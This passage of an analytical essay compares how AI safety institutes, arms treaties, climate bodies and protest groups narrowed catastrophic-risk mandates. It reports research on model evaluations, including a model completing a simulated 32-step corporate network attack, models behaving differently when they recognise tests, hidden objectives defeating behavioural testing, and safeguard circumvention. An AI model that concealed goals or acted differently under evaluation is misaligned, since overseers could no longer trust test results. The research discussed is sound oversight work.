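The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices. Developers should give agents only the access they need, watch for ways an agent could copy a model, and be able to shut agents down quickly. They should also expect agents to often find and exploit security flaws. The agencies do not yet have a scale for scoring the severity of incidents, which they list as future work. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment and one that copies itself to an outside server could both count as incidents, though the second is far more alarming.

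This approach resembles the NIH's 1976 gene-splicing rules, except that the NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored them and CAISSI has no similar power. CAISSI's staff have been thinking about such incidents for longer than the date suggests. In May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on harm from AI, which covered malfunctions and unintended actions as well as misuse (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)). The workshop grew out of Trump's AI Action Plan, so the word "demonstrable" had never completely excluded the subject.

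Staffing and independence have suffered more. The Associated Press reports departures and a rapid turnover of directors. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of the centre.

Around the time of the April dismissal, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news website The Information. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. On 8 November the Associated Press quoted two former officials as saying that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI was still formally part of the Commerce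 Department.

Peters and Hogwood warned that counting how many agencies are created and abolished would miss changes inside agencies. In this case, a count of official changes might include the new name, which altered almost nothing, but would miss the new managers.

A White House official told The Information that coordination had been a problem, which is plausible because at least four agencies were involved in testing models by the summer. Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House pointed to a new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report that Trump has commissioned from his science advisers.

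Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy in the public interest. The Associated Press compared the centre with the highway safety agency, whose researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards. No one has produced an example of a finding that the White House altered, but outsiders would have little chance of discovering one if most findings stay secret.

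Colignon's account of particular people winning and losing fits the American centre better than Selznick's account of the TVA drifting as it tried to survive. According to the *Journal*, the June order was a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some of their colleagues disagreed with it. If Lutnick had kept sole control of the centre, or Congress had fixed its duties in law, the outcome might have been different. Michels's prediction that officials will avoid offending the powerful doesn't explain much here, because the staff seem to have had little say.

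### The international network

The American institute also helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments agreed on the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The ten founding members included Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. They had no power over companies, but they could compare methods and run tests together. In one early exercise, they tested whether models' safeguards worked as well in languages such as Malay and Telugu as in English.

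In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The old name was no longer accurate, because the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names and some members, such as the European Union, had never had an institute of that name. The American office also had orders to resist foreign regulation, so belonging to a group that seemed to be preparing some would have been awkward. All the members could support measurement for their own reasons, much as the members of the climate convention could agree on more indicators in Antalya but not on fossil fuels.

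The new name does not necessarily mean less work on severe dangers, because the network only ran tests before and the name now describes that work. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes. But the network's founders had wanted a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks, and members can now meet their stated purpose by improving their methods, whether or not anyone acts on the results. They could come to treat measurement as the goal, a danger Merton would have recognised.

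### From Safety to Action to Impact

The titles of the international AI summits changed over the same period. Each host chose its own title and agenda.

| Summit | Title | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, jobs, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
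| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Seven themes, including economic growth, access to computing and "safe and trusted AI" |

Each summit covered a wider range of subjects than the last, which left less room for catastrophic risk. In Paris, President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. India was the first developing country to host a summit and wanted to discuss what AI could do for poorer countries. The number of countries endorsing the summit's declaration also grew, from 28 at Bletchley to more than 80, including the United States and China, in New Delhi. Many of these countries have no company that builds frontier models and worry more about being left out of the technology than about losing control of it.

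The new names had different causes rather than reflecting a single retreat from safety led by Washington. Trump's return explains the American renaming and probably contributed to the network's. But governments were already calling the Paris summit the AI Action Summit in May 2024, almost six months before he won the election. The British had a new government with its own priorities. "Super intelligence" appeared because Trump was trying to make AI sound more impressive and CAISI happened to have the old term in its name.

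The summits lost more in substance than in their titles. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union promised to develop shared thresholds at which an AI model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They planned to continue the discussion in Paris, but neither the Paris declaration nor the New Delhi one set any thresholds.

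## What model testing can show about catastrophic risk

Governments can't set a threshold for dangerous AI unless they can tell whether a model has crossed it. The AI institutes rely on model testing, also called evaluation, in which staff run structured trials of what a model can do or tends to do, often before its release. They use test scores as their working measure, as the SALT negotiators used missile launchers.

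### From a feared attack to a score

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts the design of a test from the decision the result will inform. Testers then ask what harm people fear, which ability would make the critical difference to an attacker, and how much of that ability is too much. In the paper's example, an official fears that software developers at a power station or waterworks could use a model to attack their own employer. There is little point in testing whether the model can help with programming or knowledge of the site, because the developers already have both. However, they may lack the skill to move between computers on the network without setting off alarms.

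AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 fits the same scheme, with some gaps.

| Step | Gekker and colleagues' example | AISI's test of Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to allow the model's deployment | What to tell government, companies and the public |
| Feared harm | An employee attacks critical infrastructure | An attacker uses AI to take over a company's network |
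| Ability tested | Moving through the network while running malicious code | Completing a simulated attack of 32 steps |
| Threshold | Standard security software would probably miss it | None stated |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the simulated attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, but the three complete takeovers show that the model can carry out the attack.

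The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools, and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the model. The testers had also given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

The weakest step in the argument is from breaching a company's network to causing a catastrophe. Attackers would have to reach systems that many lives depend on, disable many of them at once, and keep them out of action for longer than people could cope. AISI's test covered none of these steps. AISI also had no power to hold the model back, so it advised possible victims to install security updates, control access and keep logs.

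AISI's staff have at least changed the measure when it stopped being informative, although Merton would have expected them to cling to it. Their early tests used puzzles in which a model exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and that they showed little about how a model would cope with defenders. AISI built simulated networks instead, and after the Mythos result it planned harder ones with active defences.

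### From answers to a working virus

Researchers have tested how much AI helps people at several stages between asking a biology question and producing a virus, and the effect shrinks at later stages. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the next stage, writing a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet.

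In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though the difference could have been due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

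So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices using AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies.

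Even an exact figure might not settle what to do. AI companies' safety policies often set the danger point at "meaningful uplift", a real increase in what people can do with a model's help, but nobody has said whether 1.4 times would count. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that such phrases identify the right worry but are too vague to enforce consistently.

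Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier argued that a model which passes a biology test isn't necessarily dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that he wanted researchers to imagine a result that would convince policymakers to act, such as one from a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon, and work backwards to a practical test. The laboratory trial is close to what he had in mind, and its result was less alarming than the scores on computer tasks.

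### Why a failed test does not show safety

A high score shows that a model has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can change results significantly. AISI found that in late 2024 the best software built around models raised their success rate on a standard programming test by almost 40 per cent. Mythos also got further through the simulated attack the more text AISI let it process, up to the limit of the test. Users can keep finding better prompts and tools long after a model's release.

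In April 2026 Mythos failed another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved attacking an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding much from this, because the model had got stuck on ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial ones. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Some of that improvement was probably new ability, but anyone reassured by the April failure would have been wrong within weeks.

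Tests can also miss an ability by chance. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at an attack on each try, the probability that it fails ten test runs in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An attacker who ran it 50 times would have a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formally proves that tests can establish a minimum for what a model can do but never a maximum. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspection, in which inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids their surveys have missed, but model testers have no comparable way to estimate how many dangerous abilities they have failed to look for.

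Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes.

None of this is evidence of a hidden danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about the gap between tests and real use, which means a model could be more or less dangerous in use than tests suggest. It also distinguishes ability from tendency, because a model that can write malicious code may never do so unless asked. Tendencies are harder to test. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that most current safety tests work like questionnaires, and that a model's answers are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent.

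### What a test of one model leaves out

Tests of individual models can miss dangers that arise from competition between companies. Suppose three companies each release a model that scores just below a danger threshold, and all three scores are accurate. To keep up with one another, the companies have cut their safety checks from three months to three weeks. The scores would not reveal this change, although it makes a future dangerous model much more likely to go undetected. According to Rost, when one company weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

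Power could become concentrated even if no model has a dangerous ability. The campaign group PauseAI fears that if AI automates large parts of the economy, a handful of companies will gain unprecedented economic and political power. A model could contribute to this by being very good at ordinary office work, which most testers would record as a success.

Slow loss of control is similar. People might hand over research, management and security to AI systems one task at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take the work back. A tester can check whether a model can copy itself or deceive a supervisor, but has to look at companies and governments to see how much they have already delegated. The institutes can study this without testing models, and in May 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report on how people oversee AI today and how that oversight could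 weaken.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, conclude that tests of a model's abilities do not directly measure risk. Harm also depends on what attackers want, how well their targets are defended and how the two sides respond to each other. They suggest modelling the whole path from ability to harm, assigning a probability to each step, but accept that the data for this are poor.

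### The case against behavioural assurance

Laws increasingly require evidence that tests cannot provide. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, treaties and voluntary codes, including the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law of 2025. They argue that these increasingly presume there is evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or will not contribute to a loss of control. The usual evidence comes from behavioural testing, which records how a model responds to various inputs, but a model with a hidden objective could respond in exactly the same way as a model without one.

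Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot check it under similar conditions or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are good enough to show that a model has an ability, or to set limits on its bias, but they object to using the same tests to show that something is absent.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reaches a similar view on engineering grounds. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one concerned whether a Google DeepMind model could scheme against its developers. The review notes that engineers typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Testers who relied only on observed behaviour would need about three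 billion trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system met that standard.

Defenders of testing reply that regulators license aircraft and medical devices without perfect proof. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions in which they fly, but nobody understands AI models comparably well. They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One technique is the linear probe, a simple statistical test for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In one study it caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

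The probe would be less useful than it sounds if deception were rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe applied to 100,000 responses would flag nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones, but also wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones. Outside testers also seldom have the access needed to use the probe. Seth and Sankarapu admit that their proposal might replace one fragile assurance with another, and say that if a pilot fails, governments should ask companies to prove less.

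Their logical argument is stronger than their account of recent history. They treat the renaming of the British and American institutes as part of a retreat from verifying catastrophic risk, but AISI's research on loss of control grew after its name changed. They also checked only four of their 21 documents against the original legal text. Neither problem weakens their central point that a record of safe behaviour cannot prove that a model has no hidden dangers.

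### Two opposed charges of narrowness

People who worry most about extinction fear that testing replaces the question with a narrower one. An official who asks whether humanity could lose control of AI gets a percentage score on a set of tasks. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that the routine of testing and correcting models has made companies' safety claims acceptable, even though the methods can't guarantee safety. "Catastrophe" can also come to mean something far less severe than extinction. Jackson and colleagues note that California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

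Peter Kyle's speech in Munich supports part of this criticism. He said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that people had to avoid it "at all costs". He then assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access" (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He still described the harm as catastrophic but narrowed the remedies, since a government determined to prevent it at all costs would presumably keep a dangerous model off the market.

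Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work for the Existential Risk Observatory, would keep the tests and give the institutes more power. Their proposed treaty would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They also cite an argument that developers should have to produce evidence of safety before they proceed.

Other critics say AI safety was too narrow from the start, because it ignores harm to people and communities today. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) tested this on 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, then reread the likely candidates and dropped those in which safety or ethics was a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. A second model repeated the work on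 samples, and a human reader supported the original label in 96 of 131 disagreements between the models.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva concludes that harms are classed as "catastrophe" or "bias" according to who is harmed, with little regard to severity. Most AI companies' safety policies, for instance, don't include discrimination as a trigger, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

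The definitions produce some of these results. Silva classed most research on social bias in language models as ethics, and acknowledges that this partly determines the finding on race. A paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk also didn't count as mentioning harm to people, so research on preventing an engineered pandemic could fall outside the 11.3 per cent. The figures on methods depend less on such choices. They show that researchers mostly measure models and seldom study the people who use them or are affected by them.

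The study also gives some support to people worried about extinction. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about scheming, dangerous abilities, biological risk or controlling untrustworthy models. Nearly three quarters were about interpreting models' internal workings, attacking their safeguards or training them to behave well. The 1.3 per cent probably understates the share of all safety research on catastrophic risk, because each paper could have only one main subject and AISI and the companies publish much of their work outside conferences. Even so, it is hard to argue that research on catastrophe has displaced other work in academic AI safety.

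One group of critics wants a pause on more powerful models to keep a future system from escaping control. The other wants audits of existing systems, which may, for example, wrongly accuse families of fraud. Neither remedy would address the other group's concern. The two groups agree more about method, since both want evidence about consequences as well as models' scores. Research on catastrophic risk rarely provides such evidence, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did by measuring what people managed to do.

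### What governments gain from testing

Testing works best for finding faults. AISI has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, and a single success proves that a weakness exists. Testing can also measure improvement. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as to defeat those of a model released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute works with companies to strengthen these protections.

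Model testing also gives a government its own experts. The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by late 2025, so ministers no longer had to rely on the companies' descriptions of their products. The institute can be expected to think highly of its own work, but the directors' letter to Burnham supports that assessment.

Officials pay attention to test results, perhaps more than to arguments about the distant future. In April 2026 the British security minister told a conference that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in testing, and called for government and industry to work together (UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026)). Campaigners can also use narrow tests to support much broader warnings. PauseAI cited AISI's 32-step simulation while arguing that AI poses an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

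Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). A journalist had asked him in September 2026 about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan said that people should take such worries seriously, and he wanted countries to strengthen their defences, but he thought it took significant "logical loops" to turn the danger into an existential one.

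Narayan therefore shared the critics' doubts about testing but not their view of how bad things could get. He said his main concerns were cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and models that go beyond their instructions. AISI can test for all of these, which fits the fear that testing influences which dangers officials treat as real. Better defences would help against some of them but do little about a race between companies or a gradual loss of control.

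## What the cases share, where they differ, and what larger samples show

Officials who score AI models are in much the same position as the negotiators who counted missile launchers and tonnes of carbon dioxide. They can't measure the danger they fear, so they work on something measurable instead. The table compares the main cases.

| Body | Founding danger | Working measure | What people left out | Who left it out | Did the danger fall? | Did the wider framing return? |
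|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH gene-splicing committee | Engineered bacteria spreading disease | Laboratory grades, survival of weakened bacteria | Weapons, altering human genes | Scientists | The feared epidemics never came | Yes, with mirror life |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian arms treaties | Nuclear war | Launchers, then warheads | Abolition | Governments and their advisers | It grew in the 1970s; stockpiles later fell | Yes, through protest and the ban treaty |
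| Climate convention | "Dangerous" climate change | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Limits on fossil fuel production | Governments | No, but projected warming did | It never left |
| IPCC | The same | Degrees of warming, probability ranges | Most study of famine and social collapse | Authors and governments | As above | Partly, with tipping points |
| Ozone treaty | Loss of the ozone layer | Tonnes weighted by damage to ozone | Feedstocks, old equipment | Governments | Yes | It widened to climate |
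| NASA asteroid survey | A civilisation-ending impact | Share of large asteroids found | Most smaller objects, at first | NASA | Yes, for large asteroids | Only for a possible city-sized disaster |
| AISI | Misuse, loss of control, social harms | Model test scores | Bias | Ministers | Unknown | Yes, in milder words |
| US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, threats to rights | Model test scores | Rights; loss of control, in the written mandate | The Trump administration | Unknown | Partly, in guidance on incidents |

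Most of these bodies kept the most severe harm within their remit. Arms controllers narrowed the remedies they considered: they still worried about nuclear war but stopped planning to abolish the weapons. The Asilomar organisers and British ministers narrowed the range of harms. The IPCC's reports show the clearest narrowing in severity, covering heatwaves and crops in far more depth than the collapse of states. The charge that organisations survive by no longer presenting a risk as catastrophic therefore fits few of these cases.

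### Why people narrowed the task

In the climate talks, the remedies narrowed to those that nearly 200 governments would accept. Because the governments decide by consensus, oil exporters could keep limits on production out of the treaty. The need for agreement narrows a task most when a single objector can block a proposal. Ozone negotiators, by contrast, could outvote anyone who objected to a stricter limit, and within three years they replaced a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out.

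A subject can be left out because it is hard to measure, even when nobody objects to including it. American and Soviet negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them, and in 2007 the IPCC left rapid ice loss out of its sea-level projections because scientists could not model it. But difficulty of measurement is also a convenient excuse, since governments included forests in the climate accounts and left out coal mines, which are easier to count.

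Some bodies depend on the people they oversee. AISI needs companies' consent to test models before release, though there is little evidence that it has made concessions to get it. Dependence doesn't always weaken a body. The ozone treaty's expert panels relied on engineers from companies that used the chemicals, and still helped to speed up the phase-out. Manufacturers' ability to sell substitutes helped, whereas an AI company usually has little to gain from delaying a release.

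A change of government is the easiest cause to identify because it has a date. The British and American institutes opened in the same month to deal with similar dangers, and new governments removed subjects from both in the first half of 2025. Both were renamed, but AISI then grew, while the American centre's budget stayed flat and White House officials took over much of its management.

At Asilomar, experts narrowed the subject before any government agency could, partly because they feared Congress would impose harsher rules. John Evans found a similar motive among scientists who steered the debate on altering human genes towards advisory commissions. This kind of narrowing is easy to miss later, because the awkward questions may never have been on the agenda of the committee that takes over.

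### Four readings of the record

**Institutions narrow an issue in order to survive.** A permanent body needs money and cooperation every year, mostly from people who are no longer frightened. Its staff keep their budget and access by offering a modest, useful service, and lose one or the other if they keep demanding drastic action. Robert Michels saw that this can happen without anyone being cynical. The TVA fits this account well, and the American AI centre fits it in part, since it lasted by becoming the industry's point of contact in government. The NIH committee fits less easily, because its members accepted one smaller task after another and the agency's director still told them in 2025 that it was ending. AISI is also hard to fit, because although its ministers dropped bias and kept biological weapons, its budget and its research on loss of control grew together.

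**Narrowing makes large dangers manageable.** Nobody could have ordered an engineer to save the ozone layer, but engineers could replace CFC solvents one factory at a time. Astronomers reduced the fear of a global impact to a list of orbits, and checked them. Gene splicing also supports this reading, because researchers relaxed the rules as they learned more. The 1972 launcher limits are strong evidence against it, because both superpowers kept to them while adding thousands of warheads. A small task reduces a large danger only if progress on it removes some of the harm, as replacing CFCs did and limiting launchers did not. AI model tests are more like the launcher limits, since a low score may mean only that the testers failed to find an ability.

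**Narrowing removes the pressure for adequate remedies.** People who see an institution at work may reasonably assume somebody is dealing with the problem and stop demanding anything expensive. In 1983 dozens of members of the House voted for a nuclear freeze and then, within weeks, for the MX missile. Climate negotiators took more than thirty years to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. Britain has one of the world's best-funded AI testing institutes but not the binding rules Labour promised in 2024. The ozone treaty is the main counterexample, because its first modest cuts led to complete phase-outs. AISI's directors also increased the pressure on ministers with their letter of November 2026. The claim that narrowing removes pressure is hard to prove because it assumes people would otherwise have kept demanding more, and Anthony Downs thought they would have grown bored anyway.

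**The catastrophic framing was itself at fault.** Critics say this for opposite reasons. Some say the alarm was exaggerated, as it was with epidemics of engineered *E. coli* and the coal-heavy climate scenario RCP8.5. Others say it was too narrow, because people picturing the end of the world overlooked discrimination by existing AI systems, or the villagers whose land a carbon project would take. If either group is right, dropping the framing corrects a mistake. Both had a point about Asilomar, where the organisers worried too much about accidents and set weapons aside while the Soviet Union was expanding its secret programme. The ozone case counts against the view that alarms are usually exaggerated, because the 1974 warning about CFCs was sound and the hole that opened over Antarctica surprised scientists.

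Manageability explains the successes best. Lost pressure helps explain why the remedies in climate and nuclear policy stayed small, although powerful governments had their own reasons for wanting this. The survival argument is the most popular of the four but has the weakest support here, partly because politicians or founding experts often narrowed the issue before the staff had any say.

### Fifty-three protest groups

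Eight famous cases are too few to show how often any of this happens. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged the powerful between 1800 and 1945. He wanted to test the view that American politics was open to any group that organised itself. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) reviews the study and the long argument that followed.

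Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, and whether those people gained new advantages during the campaign or soon afterwards. The two answers together give four possible outcomes.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accepted the group** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
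| **Opponents did not accept the group** | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Gamson uses "co-optation" more narrowly than Selznick, for cases where a group gets recognition and nothing else. In pre-emption, the authorities grant some of what a group wants without ever accepting the group. A textbook chapter, also called *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, describes a near case of pre-emption, the Townsend movement, which in 1934 began demanding $200 a month for every American aged 60 or over. The movement never got that, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935. The nuclear freeze also looks more like pre-emption than co-optation in Gamson's sense, since Reagan returned to arms talks without accepting the campaigners as partners.

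Only 11 of the 53 groups were co-opted or pre-empted. Most won both acceptance and new advantages or won neither, so absorption was less common than the literature on it might suggest. Giugni points out that Gamson made little use of the four outcomes after defining them, and mostly analysed acceptance and new advantages separately.

In a chapter called "The Strategy of Thinking Small", Gamson found that groups with limited aims did better. Groups with a single demand succeeded more often than groups with several. The gap was wider between groups that wanted to remove or replace their opponents and the rest. Only one of the 16 groups with that aim won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37. Part of this difference comes from how Gamson scored success, because he counted a group that asked for little and got it the same as one that asked for a great deal and got it. Groups that want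 to overthrow their opponents also face much stronger resistance, so they might have failed however they presented their demands.

Gamson published his data, and other researchers reanalysed them. Jack Goldstone made the most serious challenge in 1980. He treated success as an event that could happen in any year, and asked whether well-organised groups, or groups with particular tactics, succeeded sooner. He found that they did not, and argued that broad national crises mattered far more. Gamson and others disputed his methods, and the argument was never fully settled.

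The finding about aims held up better than the one about organisation. Steedly and Foley, using more sophisticated statistics in 1979, found that success depended most on not trying to displace an opponent. It also depended on having allies, avoiding splits and keeping goals specific. In 1992 Frey and two colleagues tried three versions of the data, including one with Goldstone's corrections, and again found that trying to displace an opponent and splitting internally hurt a group's chances. They thought both strategy and outside conditions mattered.

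If Goldstone is right about crises, a standing body may contribute most by still existing, with trained staff, when a crisis arrives. AISI's experience in November 2026 fits this. But Gamson's groups were not much like treaty secretariats or testing institutes. A large share were trade unions, and most wanted something for their own members and did not warn of a future disaster. Gamson's study is therefore good evidence that narrowing a group's demands can help it win, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a group should play down the severity of a danger.

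### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A standing body might not need to sound the alarm itself if outsiders do. Radical campaigners could make a cautious institute seem reasonable, or they could discredit everyone associated with the subject. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect. Cause and effect are hard to separate in the historical evidence, because activists sometimes turn to radical tactics when their moderate rivals are already winning.

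Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tried to settle the matter in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

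Radical tactics raised support for the moderate climate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. In the other experiment, on animal rights, support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a shorter scale. Both increases are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants seemed to find the moderate group less extreme by comparison, and so identified with it more.

Radical aims made no clear difference to support for the moderate group, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, that drop was 1.9 points, about twice as large as the drop from radical tactics. Catastrophic framing is closer to an aim than to a tactic, so someone who calls for a halt to all advanced AI may lose support without making a testing institute look any more moderate. This is only an inference, because no one in these experiments heard a warning of catastrophe. Simpson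 and colleagues also acknowledge that reading about the two groups in quick succession may have exaggerated the contrast.

The best-known test outside the laboratory took place in November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) draws on surveys of 1,415 people taken before and after the protests. Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the surveys, reports that support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

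The protests probably caused only part of that rise. Each extra point of awareness went with an extra 0.09 points of support, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Even if the link is causal, greater awareness therefore accounts for only about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or roughly a third. A United Nations climate summit began during the same week and may explain much of the rest. Support for climate policies also rose, but the survey data gave no evidence that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was the reason.

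Later evidence is less encouraging for radical groups. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment with 8,001 French citizens. They read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, blocked public transport, damaged infrastructure or none of these. The extreme protests reduced support for climate policies and did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. With about 1,600 people in each of five equal groups, the experiment would very probably have detected an increase as large as the American one.

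Other studies differ on whether disruptive protest harms the wider cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which such protest damaged the activists' image but not support for climate action. They involved 178 Australian students and 511 British adults.

Any benefit to moderates may also fade. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about the moderate Fridays for Future and the more disruptive Last Generation. In the month after heavy coverage of Last Generation, commenters on left-leaning sites became more favourable to Fridays for Future, while those on right-leaning sites became less favourable. Over longer periods, the researchers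 found that the moderates made no lasting gain and that, on left-leaning sites, long exposure to Last Generation had slowed the growth in support. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, so the political split may be smaller among everyone else.

Just Stop Oil also shows that a narrow demand doesn't guarantee a clear message. The group wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, surveyed 250 people in July 2023. They found that 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. Newspapers had written mainly about the disruption.

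The group announced an end to its disruptive protests in March 2025, claiming victory because the new Labour government had adopted a ban on new licences. Berglund and colleagues think it drew attention to the issue, but say nobody can know whether the parties would have acted differently without it. Conservative ministers had also cited the protests to justify tougher protest laws. Radical allies therefore look like an unreliable source of support for a standing body, since they may help a little for a few weeks but may also give a hostile government an excuse.

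### The bodies missing from the table

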